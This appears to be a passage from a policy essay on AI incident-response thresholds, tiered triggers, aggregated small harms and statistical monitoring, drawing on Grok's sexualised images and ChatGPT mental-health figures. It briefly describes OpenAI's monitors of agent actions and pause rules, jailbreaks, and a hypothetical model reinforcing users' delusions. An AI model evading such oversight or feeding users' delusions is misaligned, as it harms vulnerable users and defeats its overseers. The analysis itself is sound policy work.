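Waiting is easier to justify when the harm is stable or a partial measure can keep it from growing. It also makes sense when the response would be hard to undo, such as deleting a model that investigators may need to examine. But if the regulator would order a shutdown whatever a test showed, it has no reason to wait for the result.

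Officials may wait too long even when they understand this. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models the decision of when to warn a leader about a coming attack. In the model, warnings can be premature but never false, yet analysts have an incentive to delay them because leaders prefer not to commit themselves until they must. Many warnings about AI systems are false, so the model fits best when responders have already found the fault and are unsure only about when to respond.

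### Provisional tiers and staged reports

A *provisional tier* is declared on incomplete facts and is due for review at a set time. The person who declares it should write down the current estimate, the main reasons for it, and what would raise or lower the tier. For example, a regulator could put the faulty dosing assistant at tier 2 for 24 hours and plan to lower the tier if the release records show that only one clinic has the faulty version. A provisional tier would also have suited the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had evidence of a failed barrier but didn't know of any victim.

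Reports can be provisional too. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for important sectors such as energy, transport and health, asks for a significant incident to be reported in stages:

| Deadline | What the organisation reports |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of learning of the incident | An early warning, which says whether the cause may be malicious and whether other countries may be affected |
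| Within 72 hours of learning of it | A first assessment of severity and impact |
| Within a month of the 72-hour report | A final report on the likely cause and the measures taken |

An incident can be significant because it could cause severe disruption, even if it hasn't yet. If an incident is still going on at the end of the month allowed for the final report, the organisation sends a progress report and has another month after dealing with the incident to finish the final report.

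The early warning requires only facts that an organisation might have on the first day. But if harm doubles every 6 hours, it grows 256-fold between the first deadline and the second. An authority that waits for the first severity assessment before acting will lose most of the benefit of the early warning.

### Triggers that don't need confirmed harm

A pre-harm trigger lets officials weigh the tradeoffs before an incident rather than during one. Gomez and colleagues want it to apply only when there is little time to intervene, no single party has a full view, and severe and irreversible harm is highly probable if nobody acts.

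That last condition seems too strict. If *L* is a thousand times as large as *C*, activation is worthwhile at a probability of about 0.1%. For instance, if someone stole a dangerous model's weights, warning other governments would take little effort and would be sensible even if the thieves would probably never manage to use the model.

But anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use this reasoning to justify almost any response to almost any alert. Legislators can limit this by listing the triggers in advance and attaching only low-burden or reversible measures to those where harm is unlikely.

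### Reversible measures first

A pause of a few hours is usually much less disruptive than a permanent withdrawal, so its threshold is lower. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's internal training and testing. When the monitoring system finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

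Under this rule, staff pause the test when they are in doubt, whereas on 27 June they let it continue. The rule also limits how long an argument can delay the response. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would save the 30 minutes, but staff would lose that time to catch a false alarm. If only 8% of severe alerts were real, automatic shutdowns would be worthwhile only if each false one did very little harm.

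In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures immediately once it has confirmed that a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, belongs to the most severe class. This puts the burden of proof on the opposite side from OpenAI's rule. The difference may be reasonable, because OpenAI's rule interrupts the company's own research, while a measure against a jailbreak can affect every customer. Even so, Anthropic could take some less disruptive steps before it has confirmed the severity, such as monitoring the suspected technique more closely.

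A reversible measure can still be expensive. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work to decide what could resume. It also paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI said the new security requirements caused great cost and delay. A pause may also do lasting damage if people depend on the system, for example, if a hospital has no other way to check for dangerous drug combinations.

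### The "no regrets" policy

Early in an emergency, managers don't know how many people and how much money they will need. Under its "no regrets" policy, WHO sends both early and generously. If the emergency proves smaller than it looked, managers can scale back, and nobody should be blamed for having sent too much.

The policy makes sense because WHO loses some travel money and working time if it sends 20 extra staff to an outbreak that fades away, but may never catch up if it sends too few to one that spreads. Protecting managers from blame also matters, since a manager who expects criticism for every unnecessary trip will probably wait for proof.

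However, the policy covers WHO's own staff and money. A "no regrets" approach is much harder to defend for measures that burden other people, such as trade restrictions or an order to withdraw an AI service. That difference may help explain why WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, even though it already had the policy in 2013. A promise not to blame WHO's managers couldn't ease officials' fears for the affected countries.

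An AI regulator could adopt the policy for investigators, technical experts and communication with other regulators, but it would still need some limit. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* points out that if alerts below a certain cost are treated as free, analysts have an incentive to issue them immediately and ignore the possibility of a false alarm.

### How many mistakes are acceptable?

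Trauma care has numerical targets for both kinds of mistake. Ambulance crews must decide quickly whether an injured person needs a major trauma centre or can go to an ordinary hospital. "Undertriage" means failing to send someone who needs the trauma centre, and "overtriage" means sending someone who doesn't. The American College of Surgeons has long used a target of no more than 5% undertriage, and has accepted overtriage of roughly 25% to 35% to meet it.

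The second target, for overtriage, can be measured in two ways. One is the share of trauma-centre patients who didn't need to be there, and the other is the share of all patients without serious injuries who were sent there. Suppose 30 of 1,000 injured people are seriously hurt, and crews correctly send 95% of them to the trauma centre. If 35% of the other 970 also go there, the centre receives about 340 people who don't need it and 28 or 29 who do. Overtriage is then 92% by the first measure and 35% by the second. Anyone who sets a similar target for AI incidents needs to say which measure it uses.

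In practice, crews have missed the undertriage target by a wide margin. *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines for Identifying Seriously Injured Persons* (Newgard et al., 2016) found that the American guidelines identified about 66% of seriously injured patients and wrongly selected about 12% of the others. The guidelines did worst with older people, who can be badly hurt in a minor fall. The 2021 version divides the warning signs into high-risk and moderate-risk groups, so crews have more than two options.

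AI regulators can also set both targets in advance, but they shouldn't copy the numbers. An unnecessary trip to a trauma centre wastes some money and a few hours of a surgical team's time, while an unnecessary shutdown of a popular AI service could disrupt millions of people. Regulators might therefore accept a 35% rate of unnecessary inquiries but not the same rate of unnecessary shutdowns.

Regulators would also have to find out how many grave incidents they missed. Hospitals can do this because doctors eventually examine most injured patients, wherever the ambulance takes them. Nobody routinely examines the AI alerts that a detector didn't flag. In the earlier example, 945.75 unflagged alerts contain half a grave incident on average, so a random check of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. A regulator would learn more by planting known test cases, or by tracing each grave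 incident back to see whether anyone had dismissed an early alert about it.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

WHO's response to the 2009 influenza pandemic is the best-known example of alleged over-classification. On 11 June 2009, WHO raised its pandemic alert to phase 6, the highest, because the virus was spreading within communities in more than one region of the world. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, and most people who caught the 2009 virus recovered without treatment.

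Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people, and later cancelled 50 million of the doses. In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the wasted money and unjustified fear. The same month, the medical journal *BMJ* reported that drug companies had paid experts who helped write WHO's guidance on pandemics. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, which made the suspicion harder to dispel.

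In 2011, an independent review committee led by the physician Harvey Fineberg reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and didn't think commercial interests had driven WHO's decisions. But it criticised the secrecy, the needlessly complex phases, and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. It also warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

The critics may have underestimated the harm as well. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a study published in 2012 estimated that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year, many of them young. Even the high end of that estimate is far below what officials had feared in the spring of 2009.

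WHO's early decision to raise the alarm seems defensible, given what it knew. The costlier mistake was letting a tier based only on breadth trigger large purchases that were hard to cancel. Governments could have prepared vaccine campaigns when the virus began to spread and kept the right to reduce their orders once they knew how dangerous it was. In 2013 WHO revised its guidance so that countries would base their actions more on their own risk assessments and less on the global phase.

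A rule that accepts some false alarms will often look foolish in a particular case. When incidents have a 29% chance of being large, shutdowns prove needless 71% of the time. Reviewers who look only at needless shutdowns will always find plenty to criticise, so they should also ask how often the rule prevented a disaster and whether officials estimated the odds sensibly. But not every false alarm is excusable. If officials give incidents a 29% chance of being large and only 5% turn out to be, the estimates are wrong and the threshold is of little use.

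### Alarm fatigue

False alarms also make people respond less well to real ones. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of hospital alarms needed no action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day may turn them down, switch them off or stop noticing them. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe the same problem among security analysts, who become less attentive and consistent when they face too many alerts under time pressure.

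This effect should be counted in *C*. Suppose the regulator's 50 needless inquiries a year tire its staff enough that they miss one more grave incident, with a loss of 50. Spread over the 50 false alarms, that loss raises *C* from 1 to 2 and the threshold for an inquiry from 2% to nearly 4%. Inquiries into flagged alerts, at 8%, would still be worthwhile. But if the regulator lowered the detector's standard to catch the remaining half a grave incident and doubled the false alarms, it might lose more through fatigue than it gained.

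Better screening can let a company act on weaker evidence by reducing the number of false alarms that reach its staff. OpenAI's new monitoring system runs lightweight detectors continuously and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of an agent's actions. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

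## What if the harm is slight in each case but very widespread?

A regulator that judges each alert separately will miss some serious harm, however well it sets its thresholds, because the harm may come from many events that each fall below the threshold.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Gomez and colleagues describe that rate as the peak, but it is one day's average, and other days may have been worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to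 Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. That is about 11,400 an hour. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated at least 1.8 million, but counted only images of women.

Nobody knows how many of the people shown had consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests. An estimated 23,000 of the images appeared to show children, and none of those should be rated as slight harm.

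Many of the other images would look minor to a moderator who saw only one. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, told reporters that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her, putting her first in a bikini and then in dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and got no response. When she reported a different post by one of the same users, X found no violation of its rules. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 or 3 out of 5, too low to meet their severity criterion for an international response.

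### Half a million ChatGPT users

The second case has no clear starting point. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI didn't say how many people that is, but Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites the OpenAI chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users, which would put the number at about 560,000.

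Gomez and colleagues include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, but OpenAI counted those separately. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each of these two groups would be about 1.2 million people. All three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

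These figures count users who may be ill, whatever the cause. Some would have been ill without ChatGPT, and a good answer may have helped them. If chatbots make some people worse, the result is a *standing condition*, which is continuing harm across a large population with no clear start, end or single event. Grok's images were closer to an ordinary incident, because they had an approximate start date and X restricted the feature in January. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of sampled Grok images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

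### Harm that shows only in the total

Small harms are hard to add up, and their causes are hard to prove. To take invented figures, suppose that 300 of every 100,000 people would have a psychotic episode in a year without chatbots, and that 330 of every 100,000 otherwise similar chatbot users have one. Chatbots would then have caused 30 of the 330 episodes, but nobody could tell which 30. For any one patient, the chance that a chatbot caused the episode would be about 9%.

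A rule that requires a probable causal link in each case would reject all 330. Yet among 800 million users, 30 extra episodes per 100,000 would mean 240,000 more people with psychosis every year. Only a comparison of whole populations could reveal this increase, and it would have to account for the possibility that people who are already unwell use chatbots more.

California's SB 53 makes the problem worse because its threshold applies to a single incident, and Gomez and colleagues found no rule in it for adding incidents together. The EU AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale, but they found no method in it for detecting a pattern.

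### Grouping incidents with one cause

DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, does have such a method. Incidents too small to report individually count as one major incident if they have happened at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month.

Suppose an AI system at a large bank charges 40,000 customers the wrong fees for 30 hours in January, and the same fault hits 70,000 other customers for 30 hours in March. On those figures, each incident crosses only the duration threshold. Together they also cross the threshold of 100,000 clients, so the bank has to report them.

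Grouping suits the Grok case because one feature of one product made all the images within a few weeks. Anyone who grouped Maddie's complaint with the others would have seen a single large failure. Incident monitors already group such events, sometimes carelessly. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers about 3 million images in one entry and calls them all non-consensual, which the Center's estimate doesn't establish. A regulator that tracked only the number of entries would count those images as one event.

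Deciding which events to group is harder in the ChatGPT case. If the shared cause is "chatbots", every distressed user of every product belongs to one enormous incident that never ends. If it is a particular version of a particular model, the group may be too small to notice. A reasonable test is whether one repair would stop all the events in the group. For example, if a model encouraged several users' delusions after the same update, those users would belong together, but users of three companies' chatbots probably wouldn't, unless all three had copied the same design.

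### Watching for a rise in minor events

Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could upset the balance between a device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers have to state beforehand how often they expect such events, how long they will observe them, and which statistical method they will use. An AI assistant that suggests drug doses for children would probably count as a medical device, so its maker would already have this duty, but a general chatbot usually wouldn't count as one.

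A trend rule needs a way to tell a real increase from chance, though it doesn't require anyone to prove what caused a particular event. Suppose a company expects 20 minor complaints a month and raises an alarm at 30. If nothing has changed and the complaints are independent of one another, the chance of 30 or more in a given month is about 2%. But the company checks every month, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is about 23%. If it checked 50 products this way, it could expect false alarms on about a dozen of them each year.

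### Testing reports as they arrive

Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm however often someone checks the data. Health authorities already use them to monitor vaccines and medical devices. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to complaints from individuals, to find groups that a system harms more than others.

For each group, the test compares two hypotheses:

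- H₀: *m* is no more than *β* × *u*
- H₁: *m* is more than *β* × *u*

Here *u* is the group's share of the system's users, *m* is its underlying share of the reports, and *β* is how over-represented the group must be to cause concern. Suppose a chatbot company sorts complaints of distress into five age groups. Under-18s are 10% of its users and the company sets *β* at 2, so it tests whether under-18s make more than 20% of the complaints.

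One version of the test works like a gambler who starts with a dollar and bets against H₀ each time a report arrives. After each report, the gambler's money, *W*, becomes

*W* × (1 + *λ* × (*x* − *βu*))

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. (Dai and colleagues track the logarithm of *W*, which gives the same result.) If *λ* is 1, a complaint from an under-18 multiplies the money by 1.8, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.8.

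If under-18s make exactly 20% of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches 50 dollars to 1 in 50. If the company raises an alarm when the money reaches 50 dollars for any of the five groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 × 2%, or 10%, no matter how long the test runs.

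Suppose that half the complaints come from under-18s, and that they alternate with complaints from older users. Each pair multiplies the gambler's money by 1.44. After 20 complaints the gambler has about 38 dollars, and the 21st, from an under-18, raises this to 69 and sets off the alarm. A smaller excess takes much longer to detect. If under-18s made 30% of the complaints, it would typically take about 140 complaints in total to set off the alarm, even with the best fixed bet. Dai and colleagues' test adjusts the bet as reports come in, because nobody knows the best bet in advance.

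An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, but its members may just complain more readily. If under-18s make at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average user, and their share of complaints is twice their share of users, then their risk is at least 2 / 1.25, or 1.6 times the average. Someone has to estimate the 1.25 from other evidence. The basic test also assumes that reports are independent, so a news story that prompted thousands of teenagers to complain at once could cause a false alarm.

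Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 groups, *β* at 2 and a 10% limit on false alarms, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest added risk. But Dai and colleagues ran the test afterwards and chose myocarditis because they already knew it mattered. A regulator in early 2021 would have needed doctors' case reports to suspect myocarditis.

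Their second trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large American lenders, in which journalists had already found racial disparities. Nobody had filed complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated them from refused applicants. The betting test needed an average of about 400 to 16,000 complaints, depending on *β* and on who was assumed to complain. Financially healthy applicants in the first group it flagged were refused, on average, at 1.65 to 1.98 times the usual rate for such applicants. These results are encouraging about the test's accuracy but less so about its speed, because a small AI service might never receive 16,000 complaints.

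If a fault harmed everyone equally, each group's share of the complaints would stay the same and the test would never raise an alarm. The test therefore can't replace a check on the overall rate, and someone must define the groups beforehand. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a looser approach, in which software sorts recent feedback from clinicians into clusters and people look for errors that may affect patients' safety. Clustering could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for, but it lacks the test's guarantee against false alarms.

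### Setting a tolerated rate

If chatbots harm some users in nearly every country every week, any rule triggered by cross-border harm will always be in effect. Officials could declare an emergency that never ends or learn to ignore the rule.

Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally, not merely because harm exists. Banks handle fraud similarly. They expect some losses, monitor them against a baseline, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. The trigger could be a sudden spike, a sustained increase or a rate above a fixed limit.

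A limit on how often ChatGPT gives bad answers would be fairer to OpenAI than a limit on the share of users who show signs of psychosis, and closer to the harm the company might cause. That share depends partly on who uses ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't control. The company does control how the model answers, and it estimated that an update had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in challenging mental-health conversations by 65%. A limit on bad answers would still be imprecise, because the clinicians who judged such answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

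The number of people harmed can grow while the rate of harm stays the same. If 0.07% of users are affected and the number of users doubles from 800 million to 1.6 billion, the number affected also doubles, from 560,000 to 1.12 million. The regulator therefore needs a limit on the number of people affected as well as on the rate. It also needs a fixed baseline. If the company compares each month only with the month before, harm can grow by 2% a month without looking unusual and be 27% higher after a year.

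The more serious objection is that a tolerated rate can make harm seem acceptable, partly because of the word "tolerated". If a regulator sets the tolerance at today's level, it has in effect told the company that today's victims need no further attention. But treating every case as an emergency would fail too, since no emergency team can work at full capacity for years. A tolerance is defensible if the regulator uses it only to decide when to add emergency measures. Below it, the company should still have to reduce the harm through ordinary safety work, with a limit that falls each year, and any death should still get its own investigation.

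The developer shouldn't choose the limit alone. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers measuring these harms currently set their own baselines implicitly.

### The six phases of a harm

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides the course of a type of harm into six phases:

| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed |
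| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents increase faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls are working |

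A type of harm can also move backwards through the phases, for instance if a safeguard stops working. The researchers think regulators may need only to keep watch in the first two phases. Rapid expansion and the endemic, unmitigated phase call for immediate investigation. The researchers also match phases to other measures, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting, audits and recertification. The model suits persistent harms better than tiers do, because a harm can stay in an endemic phase for years without being treated as an emergency.

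It is hard to tell which phase a harm is in. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers compared these records with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers used each source separately to classify each month by phase, the results matched 15% of the time, against about 10% expected by chance.

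News coverage can even rise as harm falls. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk score for self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the next six months. Anyone who relied on the database could have concluded that the suspension had failed.

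There is no compulsory record of deepfake incidents to compare with. The researchers adjusted data on 296 incidents for media attention and for the availability of deepfake software, which they estimated from the popularity of eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before raw incident numbers surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data.

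That pattern held up under several changes to the method, but the phase label didn't. The model's own rules put those 43 months in the endemic, *mitigated* phase, but the researchers called them unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had lowered the overall risk. In a finer breakdown, the last eight months had the most incidents of any period, 13.2 a month, yet their adjusted risk was close to the long-term average because deepfake software had become so common. A regulator that tolerated a set rate of incidents per tool would have seen nothing unusual in those months.

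The researchers conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase and treat the statistics as one input. That seems right, but their evidence for such panels is thin. They showed that someone could find two important changes in Californian self-driving from the news-based database alone, but they had the collision records at the time. The changes were also in how many cars were on the road, not how safe each one was.

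Someone must also be able to act on a correct diagnosis. The researchers point out that Uber could stop its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018, whereas nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied. The Grok case shows that this difference depends on who controls the system, not on the type of harm. Grok's images were deepfakes too, but one company ran the service and could restrict it within weeks.

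### Who can count the harm?

Outsiders could count Grok's images on X because Grok posted them in public. AI Forensics found that after the new safeguards on X, people could still make far more explicit images through Grok's own website and app, where most of the results are private. Part of the harm may therefore have moved to the website and app, where only xAI could measure it.

ChatGPT's conversations are private too, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its estimate. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and tools will change. With something this rare, a small change in the detector can look like a large change in people's health. Suppose 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis, and the detector finds them all but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, so the measured rate is 0.07%. If a new version wrongly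 flags 0.10%, the measured rate rises to 0.12%, an apparent increase of 400,000 people, although nobody's condition has changed. A company can avoid this confusion by running the old and new detectors on the same conversations for a few weeks and publishing both results.

Comparing companies is even harder. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and looked for "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices. Gomez and colleagues report that the study found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, and that the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. This measure overlaps with OpenAI's categories but doesn't match any of them, so nobody can add the two companies' figures or use them to tell which product is safer.

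A company that assesses its own harm also decides what to assess. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X has to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission was still investigating X in early December 2026. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave services they have built into their own out of these assessments. Without such a rule, a company could easily meet a tolerated rate of harm by leaving its most harmful product out of the count.
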